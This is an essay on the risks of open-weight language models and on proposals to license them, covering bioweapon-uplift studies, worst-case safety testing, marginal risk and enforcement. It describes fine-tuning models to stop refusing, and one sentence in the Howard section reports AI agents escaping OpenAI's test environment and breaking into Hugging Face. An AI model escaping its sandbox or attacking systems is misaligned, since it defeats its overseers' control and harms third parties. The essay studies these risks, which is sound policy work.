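In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues from MIT and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to pretend to be bioterrorists who wanted a historical influenza virus. The researchers chose a virus that would probably not spread today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants. For one to three hours, participants questioned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Meta's chat version and one that other developers had fine-tuned to stop refusing. They could also search the web.

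The chat version almost always refused openly malicious requests, but the altered version nearly always tried to answer. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. None of them obtained enough information to get the virus, although one came very close. Altering the model cost about $200. Gopal and colleagues spent another $20 training it on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

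Gopal and colleagues' results confirmed that removing safeguards is cheap, but, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, the study had no group that used only the internet. Comparing a model that refuses with one that answers shows how much the refusals hold back, but not how much the model adds to a search engine. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that published sources contained enough for a suitably skilled person to work out a plan.

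Gopal and colleagues were mainly interested in future models. They reasoned that publishing the weights of a much more capable model would spread its dangerous abilities no matter how good its safeguards were. O'Brien and colleagues' later results with filtered training data weaken that claim somewhat. Extending the argument from Llama 2 to a model that really helps also requires evidence that models help more than the internet does, which the experiment could not provide.

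Two studies in early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, did make the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues reported that neither found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for an attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs equipment and laboratory skill. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggested concentrating on later steps, for example by having suppliers of genetic material screen their customers.

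### The laboratory trial

The first large test of laboratory skill came two years later, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless stand-in and received no technical help. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

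The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times the rate without AI.

The interval is so wide because only nine participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% therefore doesn't prove that AI gives novices no help.

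Other measures favored AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 85%, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

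The participants' opinions also suggest a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and the AI group's trust in the models fell between weeks two and eight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues said that funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered the main analysis before learning who was in which group.

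Researchers tested closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. In that respect, the models resembled open-weight ones with their safeguards removed. Since open-weight models were only a few months behind in general ability, people could probably download models about as capable by early 2026.

The trial can't show what the models of 2026 would add. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial could also overstate the risk, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find. They studied only beginners working alone, so they could not measure the effect on trained biologists or on groups. They also could not measure whether patient advice from a model would persuade more people to try, because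 everyone in the trial was assigned the task.

### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that plans to publish weights can't wait for a laboratory trial of each model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative OpenAI used before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They did not release the altered version.

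The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that was already public but would not significantly advance it. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

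This is much closer to what Seger and colleagues had asked for than Meta's published tests of Llama 2 were. It also completes the fourth of the six steps, as far as written tests can. But Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no such training, and acknowledged that they were underestimating what an attacker could get from those models. That probably made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. It also means that they did not measure how dangerous the models already online could become.

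Hong and colleagues found that written tests may overstate the help a novice would get in a laboratory. An attacker could also use training methods that OpenAI didn't have in August 2025, and Z.ai's later gains from further training alone show how much that can matter. Tse and colleagues consider tests like OpenAI's necessary before an open-weight release, and want developers to test again whenever they change a model's training, its tools or the way they release it.

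Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that OpenAI had relied on its own framework and a shifting standard, with no outside oversight. It noted that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. SecureBio's part in the testing only partly answers the complaint about oversight, since OpenAI still set the standard and made the decision to release.

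### Misuse that developers can't see

People could in principle check such forecasts against what happened after a release. But nobody has a good count of how often open-weight language models were misused in 2025 and 2026, partly because developers have no record of how the models are used. Wallace and colleagues noted that "uncensored" versions of many open models were publicly available. This shows that people remove safeguards, but not what they do with the models afterwards.

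A company that runs its own models can search its logs, ban accounts and publish what it found, as OpenAI has done. Misuse of open models is harder to trace, because a phishing email looks much the same whichever model wrote it. The public record will therefore tend to contain more cases of misuse of closed models, even if criminals prefer open ones.

Tse and colleagues suggest looking at indirect signs, such as the kinds of abuse that appear on comparable closed services and the altered models that people post publicly, but they admit that these leave the evidence incomplete. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that open weights add little risk, just as a demonstration without a control group is weak evidence that they add a lot. Sexual images are an exception because victims and the public can see the harm directly.

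Transformer warned that the dangers might become clear only after a major misuse. Tse and colleagues write that any response would then have to come from people other than the developer, because released weights cannot be recalled.

### Small steps and a growing total

Developers who measure marginal risk one release at a time can miss a large cumulative increase, even if each measurement is accurate. If each of ten releases raises the risk of some harm by 10% over the previous release, the risk after the tenth is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

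*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, for instance one with 2023 technology, or with the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they mean. If developers compare each new model with those already available, every model can look safe while total risk becomes unacceptable.

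Publishing weights makes this worse because the company can't later lower the baseline by withdrawing the model, as it could with a closed one. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss added a small amount of risk, and the next developer can include gpt-oss in its baseline.

The effect can spread to closed models too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mentioned comparing their risk with that of competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase.

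Williams and colleagues doubted that companies could judge this reliably, and argued that total harm might still rise. Criminals may not know which model would help them most, or may find it hard to move from a closed service to an open model. They may also get more from two models together than from either alone. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, become more common as the number of users grows, whatever a rival does. Williams and colleagues remarked that an airline could hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had more deaths.

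A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. The complaint reflects a real puzzle. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 99.2%. Stopping any one of them would lower it only to 96%. Each could truthfully say that it added just 3.2 percentage points, although the risk from any one of them alone would be intolerable.

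Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer's choice changes. If an equally capable model is already online, a developer that withholds its own gives up the benefits of openness and prevents very little harm. But marginal risk does not determine whether the total risk is acceptable, and no single developer controls that total.

A fixed baseline would show how much risk has accumulated across releases. The Frontier Model Forum warned that moving baselines may lead to "risk creep", but that fixed ones could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others keep using weaker safeguards. Tse and colleagues tie the limit to how much harm a society can absorb, so better defenses would allow more capable releases, and they ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Those reviews would be voluntary, and if one developer stopped releasing models because the total risk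 had grown too large, its rivals would still publish theirs. A government could hold all developers under its authority to the same limit, but not those abroad.

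## Objections to licensing the development and release of models

Only a government could hold every developer in its country to the same limit on total risk, and in 2023 several people proposed doing so through licenses. Critics thought licensing would fail to stop dangerous models, or would do more damage than the models themselves.

### What a government license would have required

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues contrasted licensing with registration, which only requires developers to tell the government what they are doing.

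Most of the 2023 proposals required approval before deployment. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to drug approval, with developers able to deploy a frontier model widely once they had shown that it met safety standards. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham instead proposed licensing any company whose generative AI platform passed certain thresholds for users and sales, whatever its models could do. Guha and colleagues objected that such a rule would have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

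Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, described a fuller licensing system in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). He used Microsoft and OpenAI as examples to show how a government might issue a separate license for each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Who would apply | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The owner of the data center, such as Microsoft | Secure buildings and hardware |
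| Training | The developer, such as OpenAI | Limits on access to the weights, protection against insiders, tests at regular intervals |
| Deployment | The developer | Evidence that the model behaves safely, then monitoring of what users ask and what the model answers |

A developer that publishes weights could meet nearly all of these conditions. It could train in a secure data center, guard the weights until the release date and pass the tests. But it could not monitor what people ask the copies they run on their own computers. A regulator that required monitoring would in effect ban open weights, even for a model that had passed every test.

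### Howard: nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, thought any serious safety requirement would have this effect. He published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) four days after Anderljung and colleagues' paper, which he had been reviewing before it came out.

Howard compared a foundation model to a computer or a pen. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never help someone do harm, so the only way to ensure that people don't misuse a model is to keep it from them and offer a narrow service instead. An open model could never come with the same assurance as an approved closed one, even with the same training, because anyone could fine-tune the open one for a new purpose.

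This argument works against a regulator that demands proof of safety in every use. Anderljung and colleagues asked for less. They wanted developers to assess whether a model could cause severe harm. Regulators approve cars and drugs that some people will misuse. A developer can also test the most dangerous version of a model that an attacker could make, as OpenAI later tried to do with gpt-oss. The comparison with a pen is too strong, because O'Brien and colleagues trained models that lacked one kind of dangerous knowledge and were no worse at other things.

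Howard was right about a model that has a dangerous ability and is protected only by a removable safeguard. Its developer could get permission to sell access but not to publish the weights. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that result, at least until someone found a safe way to deploy such a model.

Howard thought licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI progress stalled. He was most worried about what would happen if AI became extremely powerful. A few companies would then have the full models while everyone else used a restricted version, and those companies could shape what people read and believe. Rich companies and governments would train their own models, at a cost he put at about $100 million each, or steal someone else's. Ambitious people would try to get onto the licensing board, which might become the most powerful body in the world.

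He wanted to give everyone access instead, because most people are not criminals and could use the same models to defend themselves. This assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers, which is more plausible for software than for pathogens. Publishing weights also wouldn't make access equal, since a company with thousands of chips can do far more with a published model than a person with a laptop.

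Howard proposed regulating how people use models instead. Governments could hold misusers liable, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful in itself because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 complicates this view, since the agents responsible had escaped from OpenAI's test environment. If Howard counted testing as a use, rules about use would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory, and they would then do much the same thing as a development license.

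### Whether drug approval is a good model

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of drug regulation, examined the comparison that licensing's supporters liked best, which was to the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, meaning that the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

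Critics of licensing argued that it works for drugs because of conditions that are easy to overlook. A drug is a particular molecule, so everyone knows what the regulator approved. The regulator knows which companies make drugs and sees when they run trials. After decades of research, doctors know which kinds of harm to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. Unapproved drugs are hard to sell widely, partly because insurers won't pay for them. A company with other drugs in development also has a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust.

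Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Other people can change a model's abilities by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, so it is hard to say when it has become a new product. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compared them to officials who ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis and didn't consider a large enough fall in house prices. The United States has more than 60,000 bank examiners but no comparable workforce for AI.

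Guha and colleagues added that a test works best when it resembles how people will use the product, as a crash test resembles a crash, but nobody knows in advance all the ways people will use a foundation model. Developers also update their models often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022 and was experimenting with approving some future changes in advance, but each of those devices does one job, whereas a foundation model can do many.

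The comparison with drug approval is even weaker for open weights. The FDA can take a dangerous drug off the market, but a regulator that approved the release of a model's weights could not take them back, and it would have little means of finding out what happened afterwards. Follow-up is poor even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later.

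Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval for AI. Better tests could meet some of the conditions, and regulators might be able to detect large training runs because the runs use so much computing power. Carpenter and Ezell also suggested that approval may work best in an industry with a few large companies, which a regulator can watch. This is awkward for supporters of licensing, because their critics feared such an industry.

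### Falling costs and surveillance

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that a license requirement would not stop malicious developers, who could ignore it. To enforce it, governments would have to monitor the data centers where people train models, and more of them every year as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. If the cost of training a $100 million language model fell as fast, a model with the same abilities would cost about $2.3 million to train seven years later.

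Kapoor and Narayanan's example from 2023 was Falcon, then one of the best open models. Its developer used 384 A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost at under $1 million, because large customers pay less.

They granted that a license only for the most powerful models might be easier to enforce, but thought it would delay proliferation by a few years at most. A supporter of licensing could accept that estimate. Anderljung and colleagues compared their proposal to an embargo that gives companies time to fix software flaws, and a few years is a long time for that.

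By 2026 even a delay of a few years looked optimistic, because open-weight developers were only months behind the best closed models and several of them were in China, where an American license requirement would not apply.

Adam Thierer doubted in 2023 that China would follow the same rules and thought preventing unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to a TIME article excerpted in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. Howard quoted a similar warning from Yo Shavit, who had himself proposed monitoring features for AI chips. Shavit wrote that fully enforcing such rules would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable.

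How much surveillance a government would need depends on how long it wants the rule to last. A training run that takes 10,000 chips happens in a large data center, which a regulator can find without monitoring personal computers. If better algorithms let developers get the same result with a 44th of the computing, the run would take about 230 chips, and many companies and universities have that many. Thierer's objection is therefore weak against a temporary rule for the largest training runs and strong against a permanent ban on models with a particular ability.

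### Who would gain

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor in AI start-ups, was suspicious of the motives behind the proposals. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he wrote that some companies that would rather not compete with open source were exaggerating the risks of AI. Some nonprofits and individuals were exaggerating them too, he wrote, and this gave legislators cover for rules that would hamper open source. He and Meta's Yann LeCun argued that governments should regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses a model, rather than the underlying technology.

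Ng may be partly right about the companies' motives, but a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, as drug companies profit from the ban on unapproved drugs. Ng and LeCun also had interests of their own, since start-ups benefit from free models and LeCun's employer published them. The companies' motives are a better reason to keep them from writing the standards than to reject standards altogether.

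One objection is that licensing favors large companies, whatever anyone's motives. Guha and colleagues pointed to the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $985 million. They also cited research that linked lobbying by doctors' groups to more licensing in health care. Other studies, however, found that licensing improved the quality of care in health professions that had been unregulated. Even Smith, who favored licensing, warned that excessive rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies.

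Licensing would burden small developers more than large ones. If a license cost $5 million in tests, staff and paperwork, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run, which a large company would hardly notice. The same license would multiply the cost of a model like Falcon by about six.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that concentration would create new risks. When thousands of apps depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere. A few companies would also decide which topics chatbots can discuss. These risks are real, but open release does not necessarily avoid them, since many apps may depend on one popular open model.

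### Can a rule be both unenforceable and stifling?

Critics of licensing often said that it couldn't be enforced and that it would crush competition. These claims seem to conflict, because a rule can't hold back people who ignore it.

A license requirement could stop universities, nonprofits and start-ups from publishing models, since they mostly obey the law, while criminals and developers in other countries could carry on. American drug laws similarly reduce legal opiate use and drive some people to illegal sellers.

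Suppose 100 groups can build a dangerous model, and licensing stops 95 of them from publishing it, which badly harms competition. The rule would greatly reduce harms that grow with the number of models in use, such as those from careless products. But it would do little more than delay a danger that needs only one published model, such as help with a pathogen, because the other five groups could still publish. The critics' combined claim that licensing harms competition and does little to prevent danger is therefore strongest for the extreme harms that motivated licensing, provided that those who break the rule are as capable as those who obey it.

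The objections that licensing holds back honest developers and misses dishonest ones were probably not strong in 2023. Only a few companies could train a frontier model, and nearly all of them would have obeyed an American or European law, so licensing them would have been fairly easy. Few smaller developers could have competed at that level even without a licensing rule. Both objections become stronger as training costs fall, because more developers, honest and dishonest, can then train such models.

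Howard thought that many companies, governments and criminals would get powerful models, and that the law would stop only the public from having them. These views are consistent, but they weaken his warning about a handful of firms. If hundreds of companies could afford their own models, as he believed, the result would be unfair to the public but not a monopoly.

### Compute thresholds

One reply to the worry about small developers is that licensing would not apply to them. Anderljung and colleagues discussed exempting models trained with fewer than about 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations. Falcon was trained on 384 A100 chips, each of which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. Even at full speed for all 60 days, they would have performed about 6.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a 160th of the threshold. Llama 2 used about a 120th, and Kimi K2.5, by Epoch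 AI's estimate, about a 17th.

The threshold would therefore have exempted every university and volunteer project of 2023, as well as Meta. This is a good answer to the claim that licensing would have ended open development at the time. It is a weaker answer to Howard, because he was defending open models at the frontier, where the threshold was meant to apply.

The same threshold would also exempt some models that worry regulators. By 2026 developers using far less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations were publishing models that were probably only months behind the best closed ones. Guha and colleagues had warned in 2023 that smaller models keep matching larger ones, so a license based on computing could miss the models of most concern. A regulator could lower the threshold, but at 10<sup>24</sup> it would cover many of the main open-weight releases.

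A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. As algorithms improve, developers can build a dangerous model without reaching it. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross it, including some whose models are no longer unusually capable. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to fix the first problem but raise it to fix the second.

The threshold works better as an easy way to decide who must run tests than as a measure of danger. It can still miss a model that becomes more capable after the main training run, as GLM-5.2 did when Z.ai trained it further to make GLM-5.3. Smith thought speed might be a licensing agency's most important quality, and a threshold written into a statute is hard to change quickly.

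### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, critics also objected that licensing would violate the First Amendment, which bars laws that abridge freedom of speech. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute told the Commerce Department that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) argues more bluntly that the government may not control AI models because they are code and code is speech.

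The idea that code is speech comes from a case about encryption. In the 1990s the State Department required a license to export strong encryption, and refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share a program he had written or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. On appeal, two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that his source code was speech, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read. They did not rule on object code, the version that only a machine reads.

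The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government settled before a new ruling. CounterPunch is therefore wrong to treat the appeal as settled law, according to Rozenshtein (2024), *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Other courts adopted the reasoning, but in 2001 the Second Circuit held that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech and still upheld an order against distributing it.

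Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that weights are more like object code than source code, because they are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read and people mostly use them to make a computer do something. Researchers can learn a lot by examining weights, but they can also learn a lot by taking apart a padlock, and that doesn't make the padlock speech. He allowed for exceptions, since a restriction on weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, and someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation.

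Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects language models. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the models are made from expression and have a good claim to be "pure speech". A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the opposite view of the models' answers, because no person is telling anyone anything when ChatGPT calls Paul the best Beatle. It accepts that a law on weights or outputs could still be unconstitutional in some cases.

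Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for weights than for the other material a developer publishes with them. His reasoning would protect training code and research papers, because they are written for people. A licensing law that covered only weights would be safer in court and nearly as effective, because people need the weights to run a model.

If weights are speech, a government license would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official approves. American courts are especially hostile to such rules. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that weights are probably not protected speech, and that even if they were, courts would probably allow a licensing system because it would have legal safeguards for developers. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop dangerous AI development, so he had a reason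 to hope for that answer. He and Mark were less optimistic about making AI research secret, because the government would have to show that publishing it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, October 28, 2026), Vagle treated the question of whether weights are speech as unresolved, but argued that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, gives an example of such protections. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court to make a ban final, and to prove there that the law did not protect the film.

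Rules like these would address some of Howard's fears about a licensing board, since the board would have to justify each refusal to a judge. They would also limit how long the board could take. The FDA's median review time for ordinary drug applications was about ten months in 2018, according to Guha and colleagues. An open-weight model that waited that long could be obsolete before its release.

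By then the American government had begun controlling the release of closed models without a licensing law. In the spring of 2026 the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to its Mythos model, according to *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. The post quotes Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, who thought arbitrary, informal decisions could be worse than formal rules because they favor people with connections. In June, according to CounterPunch, the government issued an unpublished order requiring Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint.

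By October the administration had a broader framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published this framework either, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer denied permission under a published law can argue in court that it met the conditions, but that is much harder when the conditions are secret.

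## Enforcing a licensing regime once weights can be copied

The licensing proposals of 2023 mostly described what an applicant would have to do. Suppose a developer in a country that requires a license for very large training runs doesn't apply for one. It trains a language model with 500 billion weights, using 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and publishes the weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes. A government could try to stop the model at several points between the chip seller and the last user.

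| Who handles the model | What a government could do | What would get through |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Require a license or a customer check before a large sale | Chips sold earlier, smuggled chips |
| Cloud provider | Make it identify customers and report large training runs | Runs on the developer's own chips or in other countries |
| Developer | Fine it, prosecute its managers, get a court order against release | Developers abroad, leaks, theft |
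| Hosting site | Order it to remove the files | Altered copies, foreign sites |
| Peer-to-peer network | Block links, prosecute people who share the files | Almost every copy |
| Company that deploys the model | Fine it, or hold it liable for harm | Foreign companies, quiet use inside a firm |
| Person at home | Ban possession, search computers with a warrant | Almost every copy |

### Chips, data centers and the developer

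An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, a developer would need about 3,200 chips for 90 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would cost around $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cloud provider would almost certainly notice a customer renting that many chips.

Cloud providers also need a legal duty to report large training runs. Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for them to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commerce Department proposed rules to implement this but never finished them, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

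Chinese developers found a gap in the controls on chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), barred companies from shipping advanced chips to a third country for a firm headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover a data center in Malaysia that bought the chips and rented time on them to the same firm. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

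By the White House's account, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, a case that think tank researcher Ryan Fedasiuk mentioned in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. On November 16, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posted an interim rule that requires a license to export advanced chips to any data center that may supply computing power to Chinese companies, and claimed that such rentals had been illegal since 2023. Fedasiuk welcomed the rule but said that everything would depend on enforcement. He had reason to be cautious. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. The rule may slow Moonshot's next model, but it came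 too late to affect K3, whose weights were already public.

The developer is the easiest party to stop. A company that can afford a large training run has offices, bank accounts and employees who may report violations. Until the company publishes the weights, they are stored on a few servers, and a court order can prevent their release.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly a government can stop a single company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Fable came back on July 1 with extra safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

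An essay in Lawfare pointed out that Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights the day after the order. Nobody, including Z.ai and the Chinese government, could have shut that model off for three weeks.

### Hosting sites and torrents

Most people get open weights from a few large sites, so ordering those sites to remove a model would stop many downloads. The government would need a new kind of order, though, because copyright law would not help against a developer that owns its model and wants it to spread. After LLaMA leaked, Meta could send takedown requests because it claimed the copyright and wanted the copies gone.

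The sites could also act voluntarily. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that they remove, delist or restrict models that users repeatedly link to documented misuse, and that they require people to acknowledge safety warnings before downloading. The paper is about enforcing model licenses, but a site could treat an unlicensed model the same way. Removal would miss some copies. A site can recognize an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but changing one weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights would catch most altered versions, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, but it would not catch a new model trained on the original's answers.

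Peer-to-peer sharing, which had helped spread LLaMA, removes the site altogether. On September 27, 2023, the French company Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a magnet link on the social network X. A magnet link is a line of text that contains the fingerprint of a set of files. The download works like this:

1. The user's program asks other computers on the network which of them have files with that fingerprint. Each computer keeps a small part of the directory, so there is no central index to shut down.
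2. The program collects pieces of the files from many of those computers at once.
3. It checks each piece against a list of fingerprints, so nobody can slip in an altered one.
4. It starts sending the pieces it has to other people.

Every downloader becomes a host, so Mistral could have turned off its own computers as soon as others together held all the pieces of the weights. The weights took up about 15 gigabytes, a 20-minute download at 100 megabits per second.

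A government could try to block the link, but it is a line of text that anyone can paste into an email. The government could also prosecute people who share the files, because their internet addresses are visible to other users unless they hide them. American record companies used these addresses to bring cases against tens of thousands of people in the 2000s, but music sharing continued. A torrent does stop working, however, when nobody keeps a full copy online. That may happen to a model that people have lost interest in, but probably not to one made famous by a government ban.

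Mistral's release was legal, and the company announced it under its own name. If France had required a license, the regulator would have known whom to fine. Peer-to-peer sharing makes copies much harder to remove, but it doesn't make a developer of this size harder to find.

A license requirement can prevent a model's first release far better than it can remove copies afterward. To prevent the release, a regulator must watch the few companies that can train such a model, but to remove the copies, it must find everyone who has one. If 10,000 people download the model in its first week and the police delete 99.9% of the copies, ten remain, and anyone who has one can post a new link.

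### Companies and people who use the model

Any company with servers can sell access to a model whose weights are public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks as companies that do this with Chinese models. Competition among them pushes prices toward the cost of computing.

Companies that distribute open-weight models commercially are easy to find and have a lot to lose. A government could forbid them to offer unlicensed models, or make them pay for the damage those models cause. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends that they bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm. It bases this on the EU's revised product liability law, under which a company that supplies software commercially can owe compensation even if it was not at fault. A host facing such claims would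 probably want to see a model's test results before offering it. A person who gives the model away as a hobby would not face them.

Enforcement against deployers could reach a large share of use. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many different models, according to *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Many of those customers would stop using a model if their supplier dropped it, because they do not want to run servers.

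Some people would run the model themselves. At one byte per weight, it needs seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people have those at home, but anyone can rent them for about $14 an hour, and a customer who rents seven chips looks like thousands of others. People could also shrink the model by storing its weights at lower precision, and run it slowly on a desktop computer with enough ordinary memory.

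If possessing the weights were a crime, the police would mostly discover copies while investigating something else. The law might be useful as an extra charge against someone already caught planning an attack, but it would do little to prevent attacks unless the government searched personal computers on a scale that even some supporters of monitoring considered unacceptable.

### Developers in countries without the regime

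A government that requires licenses has no direct legal power over a developer working in a country that doesn't. It can still restrict the developer's access to chips, punish domestic companies that do business with the developer, or persuade the other government to act.

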